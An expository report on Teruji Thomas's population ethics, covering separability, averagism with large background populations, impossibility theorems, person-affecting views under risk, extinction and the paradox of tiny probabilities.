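# Teruji Thomas on population ethics, tiny probabilities and the risk of human extinction

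## Who Teruji Thomas is, and his work on how to value populations

Teruji Thomas is a philosopher at the University of Oxford. His main subject is population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will exist and who they will be. He first trained as a mathematician, earning a PhD at the University of Chicago in 2006, and then held research fellowships at Oxford and Edinburgh. He earned a second doctorate, in philosophy, at Oxford in 2016. The University of Oxford's page *Teruji Thomas* lists him as a senior research fellow from 2018 onwards. For some years he worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good with limited resources. On his website, Thomas still describes himself as a senior research fellow in philosophy, working mainly on ethics, decision theory and epistemology.

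Thomas appears to have made no public statement about the risks of AI. His papers discuss human extinction in general, and his examples of possible causes are an asteroid, climate change and biotechnology.

### Ten billion lives, or a hundred billion

Thomas's Oxford thesis, *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016), opens with a thought experiment. If nobody acts, the Earth will be vaporised next year and everyone will die painlessly. People can prevent this, and humanity would then continue for a thousand generations, but everyone now alive would have to go through a period of suffering slightly worse for them than a painless death. Thomas asks whether they must do it. Some people hold that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. The most obvious reading of that view implies that the present generation should accept annihilation. Others hold that more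 good lives means more good, which implies that survival is worth almost any harm to the few billion people now alive.

Settling such a question requires a population axiology, a theory of which populations are better than others, given who exists and how well their lives go. The simplest is total utilitarianism, on which a population is better if the sum of everyone's welfare is greater. The outcomes of real choices about extinction are rarely certain, so we also need a way to evaluate prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes, each with its probability. The usual way is by expected value, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. This report uses "totalism" for the combination of these two ideas, the view that one ought to maximise expected total welfare, counting everyone who would ever exist.

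Thomas (2019) shows how much follows from this in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, a talk on a paper then in progress. Extinction in the next century would kill about eight billion people and prevent all later lives, of which there might be 10¹⁶ or vastly more. A one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁶ extra lives is worth 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, slightly more than the number of people alive. Now suppose 10²⁰ future lives are at stake, and someone can reduce the probability of extinction by one in a billion and raise the probability of a good future by the same amount. The expected gain is 10²⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹¹ lives, or a hundred billion. If future lives are about as good as present ones, that gain is more than ten times the welfare of all eight billion people alive.

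This sort of arithmetic is the main support for longtermism, the view that what is best to do depends mainly on effects on the far future. It assumes that we have reason to create good lives, which defenders of the Asymmetry deny. It also assumes that a one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome deserves a billionth of the weight the outcome would have if it were certain, and that the ten-billionth future life adds as much value as the first. Most of Thomas's work on axiology concerns the last assumption.

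### Separability

It rests on a principle called separability, which allows anyone comparing two outcomes to ignore people whose existence and welfare are the same in both. Let X and Y be two possible populations and Z a third group that will exist either way. Separability holds if X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set much of the agenda for population ethics, argued that whether we should have children cannot depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The same seems true of aliens on the far side of the universe.

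Thomas gave the principle its own chapter, "Separability in Population Ethics" (2022). The abstract on PhilArchive, an open repository of philosophy papers, describes separability as plausible in its own right, "at least as a principle of beneficence", and as the key to some of the best positive arguments in the field. The qualification matters because someone whose only aim is to benefit people has no reason to consider Z, because the choice doesn't affect Z. Someone who also cares about equality may need to consider Z, since the gap between X and Z could be part of what makes an outcome bad.

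The chapter's central result is an "additivity theorem", which leads from separability to total utilitarianism and its close relatives. Roughly, if it makes no difference which person has which level of welfare, a population amounts to a list of how many people live at each level. Separability lets us ignore whatever two lists share when we compare them. So if twelve lives at level 1 are worth exactly as much as one life at level 10, this is true whoever else exists. If, in addition, any two populations are comparable and no difference in value is infinitely larger than another, there is a fixed exchange rate between all the levels. Each level w then gets a number f(w), and the value of a population is the sum of f(w) over everyone in it.

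Total utilitarianism and its relatives differ in their choice of f. If f(w) = w, the view is total utilitarianism. If f(w) = w − c, it is critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above the level c. If f is a curve that flattens as w rises, the view is prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. On all of these views, the value of the future is proportional to the number of people in it, other things equal, so the 10²⁰ argument works on any of them if f is positive for the lives those people would have. If the critical level is higher than the welfare future people can expect, the same reasoning implies that their existence would be astronomically bad.

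Totalism must evaluate prospects as well as outcomes. In his thesis, Thomas defends a "veil of ignorance" principle for doing this, drawing on joint work with David McCarthy and Kalle Mikkola. Very roughly, the moral evaluation of a prospect matches the evaluation of a self-interested person who does not know which individual they will turn out to be. The principle's implications depend on how good or bad a chance of never existing is for that person. Some answers lead quickly to generalised forms of total utilitarianism. But if life cannot be better or worse for someone than non-existence, every option Thomas explores has serious problems.

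Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare, violates separability. Suppose 1,000 people exist whatever we do, and we must add either 1,000 people at welfare 1 or 10 people in agony at welfare −50. If the existing people average 0, adding the mildly good lives raises the average to 0.5 and adding the agonised lives lowers it to about −0.5, so the view correctly favours the mildly good lives. If the existing people average 10, adding the mildly good lives lowers the average to 5.5, while adding the agonised lives lowers it only to about 9.4. An averagist must now prefer to add the agonised lives, though only the welfare of people unaffected by the choice has changed. Thomas calls this sort of case fatal for the view.

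### Why averaging does not escape the argument

Averagism seems to offer a way out of longtermism. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine 10¹⁰ people, all at welfare 1. We can either raise all of them to 2 or leave them as they are and create n new people at 1.5. A totalist will create the new people if n is large enough, but an averagist never will, because adding them always leaves the average below 1.5, while raising everyone brings it to 2.

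A large enough population elsewhere can overturn that verdict. Suppose there are N background lives, unaffected by the choice, with average welfare a. Adding n lives at level w changes the average from a to (Na + nw)/(N + n), which is a rise of

n(w − a)/(N + n).

When N is much larger than n, the denominator is close to N whichever option we pick. Dividing by the same number does not change the order, so the averagist ranks options by n(w − a). This is critical-level utilitarianism, with the average of the background population as the critical level, and the value of new lives grows in proportion to their number.

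Tarsney and Thomas also work out how large N has to be. V(X) is the sum of (w − a) over the people in X, and |X| is the number of people in X. If V(X) is greater than V(Y), the averagist agrees that X is the better addition once N exceeds (|X|V(Y) − |Y|V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y)). In the example above, with a background average of zero and a very large n, the threshold is only about 3.3 billion lives.

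The actual background is far bigger than that. Around 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. For other mammals, Tarsney and Thomas take a low estimate of 10¹¹ alive at any time, assume a tenth die each year, and multiply by the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out to get 6.6 × 10¹⁷. Including all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Keeping today's human population going until the Earth becomes uninhabitable would produce about 10¹⁷ future people. Settling space could produce vastly more, but then the background might include other civilisations, and at least 99% of the universe is beyond our reach.

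They apply this to extinction risk by asking how much average welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the probability of catastrophe slightly. They assume 10¹⁰ present people at welfare 1, 10¹⁷ future people at welfare 2, a background average of 0, and an initial risk of 50%. The last column below, calculated from their exchange rates, shows the sacrifice worth making to lower the risk by one in a hundred million.

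| View | Background lives | Welfare per unit of risk | Worthwhile sacrifice, as a share of present welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | 0 | 2 | 0.000002% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 4,000 | 0.004% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 20 million | 20% |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | any | 20 million | 20% |

The figure of 10¹³ is their lower bound for past mammals, with each animal weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons for readers who doubt that a mouse should count as much as a person. In that row the stakes are already large, but they grow with the size of the background population. They hardly depend on the size of the future population, as is also the case with no background. Averagists and critical-level utilitarians fully agree only when the background population is also much larger than the future one.

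One proposal lets averagists ignore the dead and the distant by averaging only over people in our causal future. Tarsney and Thomas reply that it is hard to see why improving one's own region of spacetime should matter if the world as a whole gets worse. They also construct a case in which two people who hold this theory and have perfect information reach an outcome that both think is worse than another they could have reached. The first chooses between creating one person now at welfare 0 and one person later at −1. The second, acting later, chooses between creating three people at 5 and one at 6. If the first creates the person at 0, that life is in the past for the second, who then creates the one person at 6, and the first's average is 3. If the first instead creates the person at −1, that life still counts for the second, who does better by creating three people at 5, and the average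 is 3.5. So the first chooses the life at −1, though both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by three at 5.

The weak point is that nobody knows the value of a, which I would consider serious if the paper's claims were less modest.

If the background population is mostly small wild animals, its average welfare is probably slightly below zero, which favours preserving humanity. But a background of flourishing alien civilisations could have a higher average than future humans will ever reach, and averagists would then have to count our survival as a loss on the same enormous scale. The result shows that the size of the future matters to averagists, but not whether they should want that future to happen.

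The same kind of convergence occurs in many other theories on which the value of a life depends on who else exists, including several egalitarian ones. Because of this convergence, averagism also loses one of its main attractions, its way of avoiding what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

### The Repugnant Conclusion and the impossibility theorems

The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that an enormous population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Total utilitarians have to accept it because, for example, 101 million people at welfare 1 have more total welfare than a million people at welfare 100. Averagists reject it when no one else exists, but if there is also a large background population with average welfare zero, they too must prefer adding the 101 million people to adding the million. Tarsney and Thomas call this result Repugnant Addition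 and find it nearly as hard to believe as the Repugnant Conclusion.

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has argued, in six "impossibility theorems", that no other theory can do better. Each theorem lists conditions that seem undeniable and proves that no population axiology meets them all. Thomas (2018), in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, finds two gaps in the theorems. An early version of the paper, which is the first chapter of his thesis, gives the details.

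Several of the theorems involve lowering welfare in steps, starting from a population of blissful lives. Under the Quantity Condition, a small drop in everyone's welfare is acceptable if the population grows enough. Applying the condition repeatedly leads to a population whose lives are "drab", Thomas's word for barely worth living, but which is supposedly better than the original one.

The argument also needs an assumption that Thomas calls Small Steps, which is that a finite number of small reductions leads from any blissful level to any lower drab one. To show that someone could deny it, he describes a theory called total lexic utilitarianism. Suppose that two things make life good, love and money, and that a little love is worth more than any amount of money. A blissful life has some love in it and a drab life has none. The theory ranks populations by total love and uses total money to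 break ties. No number of drab lives can then outweigh a single blissful one, so the Repugnant Conclusion is false. If a "small" difference means a difference in money alone, the Quantity Condition is true, but Small Steps is false because small reductions never turn a life with love into a life without it.

Thomas says that love and money are just an illustration. The theory requires only that infinitely many levels lie between a neutral life and the lowest blissful one, which can itself be very good. This is his reply to the objection that a life with the least possible amount of love must be barely worth living. He does not endorse the theory. He uses it to argue that denying Small Steps would be surprising but not repugnant, so the assumption needs its own argument. The theory also satisfies separability. Under it, a future of 10²⁰ blissful lives would keep its enormous value, and only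 a future of drab lives would be worth less.

The other gap concerns equality. If a population has a million people at welfare 100, adding 99 million people at welfare 1 surely makes things no worse. If everyone is then moved to welfare 2, total welfare rises from 199 million to 200 million and inequality disappears. This looks like an improvement, but it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion again. The levelling step relies on what Arrhenius calls the Inequality Aversion Condition, under which it is worthwhile to lower some people from a high welfare level to a middling one if this raises enough others from a low level to the same middling one.

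Thomas doubts that this has much to do with equality. Ordinary total utilitarianism satisfies the condition and the lexic version violates it, although both treat a unit of welfare the same way whoever receives it. The condition requires that enough tiny gains can make up for the loss of every blissful life in the world, and many people who care about equality would reject that.

Defenders of the condition sometimes derive it from a seemingly more innocuous principle, that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare. But the framework of the theorems only ranks welfare levels, without specifying how much better one level is than another. Different ways of assigning numbers to the levels therefore produce different totals and contradictory versions of the principle. Thomas compares this with weighing coins. Even if heavier coins always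 have a higher face value, the total weight of a pile is a poor guide to what the pile is worth. Arrhenius has a better derivation, which starts from a small loss to one person and repeats it until the losses are large, but it also depends on Small Steps.

### Vagueness

Even if Small Steps is true, Thomas has another reply: arguments down a ladder resemble the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Most philosophers attribute the paradox to the vagueness of "heap". They deny that every removal leaves a heap, even though there is no particular removal that clearly fails to. Thomas suggests that "better than" is vague in the same way. On this view, a larger population stops making up for lower welfare somewhere on the way down, but at no definite point. The Quantity Condition would then be false without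 having any determinate counterexample, which could explain why it looks so convincing.

Philosophers call arguments of this form spectrum arguments. In the PhilArchive abstract of "Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?" (2022), Thomas concedes that they differ formally from the paradox of the heap, but claims that at least some of them still arise from vagueness. This leaves room for a satisfactory theory despite the theorems, but does not supply one. In his thesis, Thomas admits that the toy models he uses to show that the position is consistent "do not seem very promising in themselves".

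### What happens when risk comes in

The thesis also raises a problem for the theories these gaps leave open. The argument targets the view Parfit held late in life, that each extra life worth living adds value that does not diminish, but that no number of mediocre lives is as good as many excellent ones. Suppose A is a world of many excellent lives, Z is a larger world of lives barely worth living, and Z+ is like Z but with ten times as many people. If a gamble has a small enough chance of yielding A, say one in a trillion trillion, and otherwise yields Z, it seems worse than getting Z+ for certain.

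Suppose, for example, that the gamble is already worse when the chance of A is one in a hundred. The step from Z up to A then cannot be a million times as large as the step from Z up to Z+, or the gamble would be better even at those odds. But the value of extra lives does not diminish as more are added, so a world with a trillion times as many people as Z+ is better than Z by more than a million times as much as Z+ is. This world is therefore better than A, although every life in it is barely worth living. Thomas adds that appealing to vagueness does not defeat the argument, because it uses only rough comparisons of size.

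Elliott Thornley used risk to give a general reply to the first gap. The University of Oxford's page *Elliott Thornley* lists his paper, "The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)", under 2021. Finite fine-grainedness is Thornley's name for Small Steps. Even if no series of small reductions leads from a blissful life to a drab one, a series of small changes in probability does, starting with a 99% chance of bliss and a 1% chance of drabness, then 98% and 2%, and so on. Thornley restates Arrhenius's conditions so that they apply to prospects, and a slight increase in one person's risk of a worse life is acceptable if enough other people benefit. The impossibility then follows without any assumption about how welfare levels are spaced.

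He explains the idea with fruit in an online comment posted as elliottthornley. Someone may think that one apple is better than any number of oranges, and that oranges are better than bananas. This person can have either an apple and some bananas for certain, or a very slightly smaller chance of the apple together with a great many oranges. The second option seems better, but a long enough series of such exchanges leaves little or no chance of getting the apple.

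A defender of total lexic utilitarianism can refuse the first exchange, but must then accept that the slightest chance of a blissful life outweighs the certainty of any number of drab lives. It is hard to see this as more comfortable than the Repugnant Conclusion. Thornley himself thinks that a theory which implies the Repugnant Conclusion can still be satisfactory.

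## Whether we must create good lives, and what follows for extinction

Almost all the theories in the previous section imply that we sometimes have reason to create people simply because their lives would be good. Defenders of the Asymmetry disagree. They consider a choice between creating no one and creating some extra people, with no effect on anybody else. In their view, we ought not to create the extra people if their lives would certainly be bad, and we may create them but don't have to if their lives would certainly be good. Thomas explains the motivation for this view: someone with a bad life can complain that we created them, but if we don't create a happy person, nobody exists who could complain.

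It follows that, in a straight choice, we may let humanity go extinct rather than bring about 10²⁰ flourishing lives. But real decisions about extinction involve probabilities, and the Asymmetry only covers outcomes that are certain. In the written version of *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas tries to build it into a complete theory that also handles risk. He considers only reasons of beneficence, leaving out rights, equality and any value that humanity's survival has apart from people's welfare. He later published the paper in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, but some of the material on cyclic choices and what he calls "hard" views is only in the 2019 working paper.

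### Minimising harm

The best-known theory of this kind is the Harm Minimization View. On this view, the harm an option does to someone is how much better off they could have been under the alternative that is best for them, counting non-existence as zero. We ought to choose the option that does the least total harm to the people who exist in it. Creating Eve at welfare −1 does one unit of harm, because she would have had zero if we had not created her. Creating her at welfare 1 does no harm, and neither does creating nobody, so the view implies both clauses of the Asymmetry.

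The natural way to add risk is to minimise expected harm. Suppose Eve will have welfare 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge, which is very unlikely. Creating her involves a little expected harm and not creating her involves none, so on this view we ought not to create her. Since any child might have a bad life, the same reasoning rules out having children. Thomas thinks the choice should depend instead on whether Eve's life would be good in expectation.

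Another proposal measures harm by the loss in a person's expected welfare. But if non-existence counts as zero welfare, failing to create Eve harms her, and the proposal comes close to totalism. Making an exception for people who are certain not to exist does not help much, because an option that gave Eve even a minute chance of existing would then count as very harmful to her.

The view also goes wrong without any risk. Suppose we can create Eve and Cain at welfare 10 and Abel at −1. On this view, the only harm is Abel's, so we ought to create none of them. Any long future will contain some people like Abel, so the view favours extinction however many good lives that future would also contain.

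### Why the two cases go together

Thomas argues that we must decide these cases alike, even though Eve runs a small risk for a large benefit to herself, while Abel gets nothing in return for his bad life. His argument uses three principles about when two choices call for the same answer. The principles refer to the combination of welfare levels that a person would have under the different options, such as non-existence under one and 10 under the other.

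- Personwise Supervenience: if each person has the same probability of facing each combination in two choices, the same options are permissible in both.
- Statewise Supervenience: if, in each possible state of the world, the same number of people face each combination in two choices, the same options are permissible in both, whoever those people are.
- Scale Invariance: giving everyone the same number of clones, with exactly the same welfare in every state, makes no difference to which options are permissible.

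The Supervenience Theorem shows that if a theory satisfies all three principles, its verdicts on risk-free choices determine all its other verdicts, as do its verdicts on choices in which only one person might exist. The proof assumes finitely many possible outcomes with rational probabilities.

We can replace Eve, Cain and Abel with Ann, Bea and Cat, and let a fair three-way lottery pick which of them gets −1 while the others get 10. Whatever the result, two people get 10 and one gets −1, so Statewise Supervenience requires the same answer as before. Each woman now has a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of −1. Personwise Supervenience then lets us rearrange the outcomes so that all three get 10 on two of the lottery's results and −1 on the third. They are now clones, and Scale Invariance allows us to drop two of them, which leaves a gamble on one person.

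The coin case differs only in its numbers. If the chance of the coin landing on its edge is one in a million, creating Eve is equivalent to creating a million people for certain, of whom 999,999 have welfare 100 and one has −1. Anyone who accepts the principles and allows creating Eve must also allow creating the million people.

Someone who still thinks that Abel's case is special has to reject one of the principles, most obviously Statewise Supervenience. Thomas defends it with an idea from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Suppose the three people we might create are called Eve, Cain and Abel, but also Ann, Bea and Cat, and we have no idea which names belong to the same person. Under the second set of names, each person has a one-third chance of −1, although the choice is the same. Thomas admits that the argument looks suspicious. But a critic has to explain which names we should reason with,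 which is hard.

The theorem generalises earlier aggregation theorems by McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, in a tradition that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. In *The Multiverse and the Veil*, a talk he gave after the journal accepted the paper, Thomas states the theorem with just two principles. He explains the reduction to one person as another use of the veil of ignorance, behind which a person has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone involved.

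None of this presupposes the Asymmetry. Someone who ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare and accepts the principles must maximise expected total welfare. They cannot use risk aversion about the total to escape what expected value implies about tiny probabilities. An averagist who accepts the principles must maximise expected total welfare divided by expected population, a ratio that is not itself an expected value.

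The principles break down for infinite populations. If infinitely many people have welfare 10 and infinitely many have −1, we can match a thousand happy people to each unhappy one, or a thousand unhappy people to each happy one. Behind the veil, these two matchings correspond to very different gambles, yet the principles would require us to evaluate both gambles the same way. Thomas can restrict the principles to finite populations, but concedes that this is unsatisfactory without a further account of the infinite case.

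### Narrow or wide, soft or hard

Given the theorem, Thomas needs only a theory for risk-free choices. He leaves two questions about it open.

One difficulty is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Suppose we can create either Eve at welfare 1 or a different person at welfare 10. "Wide" views require us to create the better-off person, while "narrow" views permit either choice. The question matters a great deal for attempts to improve the future, because most policies with large long-run effects change who will be born. The wide verdict is intuitive, but if we have no reason to create good lives, it is hard to explain why we have more reason to create the better-off person. Thomas also cites David Boonin's defence of the narrow verdict and suggests that it is no worse to create a horse with a good horse's life than a human with a better one.

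In *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, Risberg replies that Boonin's argument would also permit creating someone whose life is not worth living instead of someone whose life is worth living. Thomas's narrow theories avoid this objection because they count bad lives separately.

The other question is whether creating good lives can justify making people who exist anyway worse off. Suppose Adam can exist alone at welfare 10, or Adam, Eve and Cain can all exist at welfare 9. "Soft" views permit either option, while "hard" views require the first, because they don't allow us to make Adam worse off in order to create Eve and Cain.

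Thomas writes R(x/y) for the strength of the reasons to choose x over y. If it is positive we ought to choose x, if it is negative we ought to choose y, and if it is zero we may choose either. His narrow, soft formula is

R(x/y) = [N(x) − N(y) + B(x) − B(y)] offset by [G(x) − G(y)].

N is the total welfare of the necessary people, who exist under both options. B is the total welfare of contingent people with bad lives, and G is the total for those with good lives. "Offset" means that if the second bracket has the opposite sign to the first, it can reduce the first to zero but cannot change its sign. If both have the same sign, the second has no effect.

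In Adam's case, the first bracket is 10 − 9 = 1, in favour of leaving him alone. The second is 0 − 18 = −18, which cancels the 1 and leaves zero, so both options are permissible. Under the narrow, hard formula, good contingent lives can offset only bad contingent lives. Adam's loss is then not offset, so we ought to leave him alone. To allow for risk, we replace each total with its expected value.

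Wide views match as many contingent people in one option as possible with contingent people in the other, and treat the matched people as though they were necessary. Thomas adapts this from the "counterparts" in Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, but uses averages instead of pairing particular people. If one option has five contingent people and the other has eight, five-eighths of the eight's total welfare counts fully. The other three-eighths belongs to the excess population, and counts against creating them if it is negative. If it is positive, it can offset other reasons on a soft view but has no effect on a hard one.

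Thomas leans towards softness. If Eve's and Cain's happiness can justify creating Abel, it would be odd if it could not justify a small cost to Adam. The theorem also supports softness, because it implies that Adam's case is equivalent to choosing between a one-third chance that a single person exists with welfare 10 and a certainty that they exist with welfare 9. Melinda Roberts, who defends the hard verdict, thinks either option is permissible in that choice. But softness always permits whatever would maximise expected total welfare, which has the uncomfortable consequence that we may impose on the present generation any sacrifice totalism would demand.

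### Choices that run in a circle

Choosing among three options is harder. In "Alone", only Adam exists, at welfare 100. In "Equal", Adam, Eve and Cain each have 105. In "Unequal", Adam has 95, and Eve and Cain have 125 each. On the narrow, hard view, we ought to choose Equal over Alone, because it is better for Adam by 5 and the new lives are good. We ought to choose Unequal over Equal, because the same people exist and their total welfare is 30 higher. But we ought to choose Alone over Unequal, because it is better for Adam by 5. So whichever option we choose, we ought to have chosen another over it.

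Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with one majority preferring x to y, another y to z, and another z to x. Thomas therefore borrows the "beatpath" method, which Markus Schulze devised for voting. A path from y to x is a sequence of options, starting with y and ending with x, in which we ought to choose each option over the one before. The path is as strong as the weakest reason for any of these choices. If the strongest path from y to x is stronger than any path back, x is beatpath-better than y. An option is permissible if no other is beatpath-better than it.

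The direct path from Equal to Unequal has strength 30, while the path back, through Alone, has strength 5, which rules out Equal. Between Alone and Unequal, the strongest path in each direction has strength 5, so both are permissible. The method always leaves at least one permissible option in a finite set, as long as we can compare the strengths of all the reasons.

It also selects any option that we ought to choose over each of the others, which the Harm Minimization View can fail to do. Suppose Adam can exist alone at 10, Adam and Eve can both exist at 20, or Adam can exist at −200 and Eve at 100. We ought to choose the second option over either of the others. But the Harm Minimization View requires us to leave Adam alone at 10, because a life at 20 "harms" Eve by 80 compared with the third option.

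### The extinction test

Thomas ends by applying the four views to extinction. Under the status quo, A, humanity will probably have a great future of about 10²⁰ lives, all well worth living. There is also a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of a "drab" future, with just as many people but lives that are on average barely worth living. Option B replaces the possible extinction with a great future, while option C replaces the possible drab future with a great one. Both options make present people worse off by the same amount.

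| View | A or B | A or C | B or C | All three available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | either | C | either | B or C |
| Narrow, hard | A | C | either | C |
| Wide, soft | either | C | either | B or C |
| Wide, hard | A | C | C | C |

None of the four views requires B, and the hard views forbid it when A is the only alternative. But all four reject A when C is available. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry can decline to make sacrifices for humanity's survival, but must still make them so that its future is less drab.

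These results depend on several assumptions. B and C have the same expected total welfare, and totalism would permit both and forbid A. The drab future and the great future that would replace it contain entirely different people. Some of the drab lives are bad, and their expected total badness exceeds the loss to present people.

This last assumption is easier to satisfy than it may seem. If 1% of the 10²⁰ drab lives had welfare −1, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of that future would avert 10⁹ units of suffering in expectation. That would justify a loss of up to an eighth of a unit for each of the eight billion people alive. Only the narrow views need the assumption. For the wide views, it is enough that A and C have the same expected population and C has more expected welfare. If every drab life were slightly good, the narrow, soft view would permit A, and the narrow, hard view would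 require it.

Even with the bad lives, the narrow, hard verdict depends on whether we compare the two options before or after letting good lives offset bad ones. Thomas first compares the bad lives across the two options, then lets the difference in good lives offset the result. One could instead let the good lives in each future offset the bad lives in the same future. We would then have no reason to avoid the drab future, since its lives are good on average, and we would have to choose A. Thomas tentatively rejects this version and says he knows of no earlier discussion of the issue.

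### Objections

*How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson 2023) argues that rejecting longtermism on purely moral grounds has serious drawbacks. Suppose one outcome gives a present person a great life and two future people okay lives, while a second gives the present person an okay life and two different future people great lives. If it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, the second outcome is just as good as a third, in which the same people exist as in the first, but the present person and one future person have great lives and the other future person has an okay life. The third outcome is better than the first for one person and worse for nobody, so it is better. If "better than" is transitive, the second outcome is therefore also better than the first.

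Thomas can accept all of this, because Wilkinson's argument is explicitly about which outcomes are better, not what we must do. Thomas agrees that betterness is transitive and suggests that it may well track total welfare, but denies that we must always do what is best. Wilkinson extends the argument to larger populations by assuming that adding an excellent life to an outcome that is already an improvement does not make it worse. But the extended argument assumes that even the worse outcome has more future people than present ones. It supports making the future both better and larger, which is closer to C than to B.

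In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley (2024) objects more directly to every theory on which we may, but need not, create good lives. Against wide views, he imagines that we first decide whether to create Amy at welfare 1, and later whether to create Bobby at 100. Each time, we may choose either option. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we produce the outcome that a wide view forbids when we choose between them in a single decision.

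Thornley, posting as EJT (2024), illustrates this in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* with two levers. One creates Amy, and the other prevents Bobby's existence. If you may pull both levers separately but not when someone has tied them together, permissibility depends on a piece of string. If pulling both is wrong either way, whether you may have a child can depend on whether you turned down the chance of a happier one decades ago. A commenter on Thornley's paper replied that creating only Amy is wrong if you knew that both choices were coming, and otherwise is just bad luck. Thornley answered that your duties would then still depend on a choice made long before. Thomas sets sequential choice aside, so his wide views do not resolve this dilemma.

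Thornley argues against narrow views by adding the option of creating both Amy and Bobby at 10. Creating Amy alone at 1 now seems wrong, since she could have had 10 and Bobby a good life. Creating both at 10 also seems wrong, since Bobby could have had 100. But if we must create Bobby alone, adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this to a diner who orders apple pie, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry.

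Thomas's narrow theories have this last implication. On the soft formula, there is a reason of strength 9 to choose both over Amy alone, and one of strength 80 to choose Bobby alone over both, so the beatpath rule permits only choosing Bobby alone. The same thing happens in the extinction test on the narrow, hard view. B is permissible when C is the only alternative, but becomes wrong when we add A, which is itself wrong. A defender can reply that the extra option changes who has a complaint, since Amy has a complaint about a life at 1 if she could have had a better one, but not otherwise.

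That reply seems reasonable for Amy and Bobby, but the same feature has larger consequences in a case by Tomi Francis, which Thornley also discusses. A hundred people exist at welfare 40. We can leave things as they are, create ten billion more people and put everyone at 41, or create the same ten billion at 100 and leave the original hundred at 40. Francis uses the case to argue that creating happy people is good. When only two options are available, all four of Thomas's views say that we ought to choose the second over the first and the third over the second, but that we may choose either the first or the third. When all three are available, the beatpath rule requires us to create the ten billion at 100.

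The soft views require this even if it would reduce the original hundred from 40 to 1, a sacrifice that would be optional without the middle option. If the two larger options would create different people, as they would in practice, the narrow, soft view permits either, but it still forbids the status quo. So whether we may let humanity end depends on our other options. On the soft views, a single option that left present people slightly better off and added only good lives would make extinction wrong. But any long future would contain some bad lives, and if their badness outweighed the gain to present people, the narrow, soft view would permit extinction if that future were the only alternative. The hard views can permit extinction even when all the added lives are good. In the earlier case of Adam, Eve and Cain, they permit Alone, although Equal is better for Adam and adds only good lives.

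## Tiny chances of enormous gains

The argument from 10²⁰ future lives also assumes that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving those lives is worth a billionth as much as saving them for certain. If this holds for every probability, however small, we should sometimes give up a guaranteed benefit for a gamble that will almost certainly yield nothing. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that every way of avoiding this conclusion is also hard to believe.

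Nick Beckstead wrote the original draft from a chapter of his 2013 doctoral thesis at Rutgers University. Thomas was responsible for most of the revisions and new ideas in the published version. In a talk of the same title, Thomas credits Beckstead with the main ideas.

### The devil's deals

You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works only with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so your expected years of life grow almost tenfold. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but it works only with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻²¹. The ticket fails, and you die that night.

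Each trade looks good, but making all of them looks disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how good prospects are must have at least one of these properties:

- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" fall in probability, there is some finite payoff x and some slight fall from p to q such that no finite payoff with probability q is better than x with probability p.
- Recklessness: for any finite payoff x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for certain.
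- Non-transitivity: for some prospects A, B and C, A is not better than C, even though it is better than B and B is better than C.

Other philosophers use "fanaticism" for nearly the same thing as recklessness.

The proof begins with a theory that is neither timid nor non-transitive. Because the theory is not timid, a big enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability, for some standard of what counts as slight. Starting from x for certain, we can therefore lower the probability in slight steps to any target above zero, each time raising the payoff enough to make the new prospect better than the previous one. If a relative fall of 0.1% counts as slight, reaching one in a trillion takes about 27,600 steps. By transitivity, the final prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

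Beckstead and Thomas assume that the numbers close to any given probability include an interval around it. The steps therefore don't have to keep shrinking towards some threshold without passing it. One slight step can land on the threshold and another can go below it, so a finite number of steps is always enough. They set non-transitivity aside, though they think it reasonable to become more confident in it after seeing the problems with the alternatives.

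### Ways to turn the devil down

The simplest reason to stop trading is that the value of extra years has an upper limit. Suppose y years are worth y/(y + 100), which approaches but never reaches 1. The fifth trade raises the expected value of your ticket to 0.9940 and the sixth lowers it to 0.9939, so you should stop after five. Without a limit, anyone who maximises expected value is reckless. For any payoff x and any chance p, however small, some payoff y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so a chance p of y has more expected value than x.

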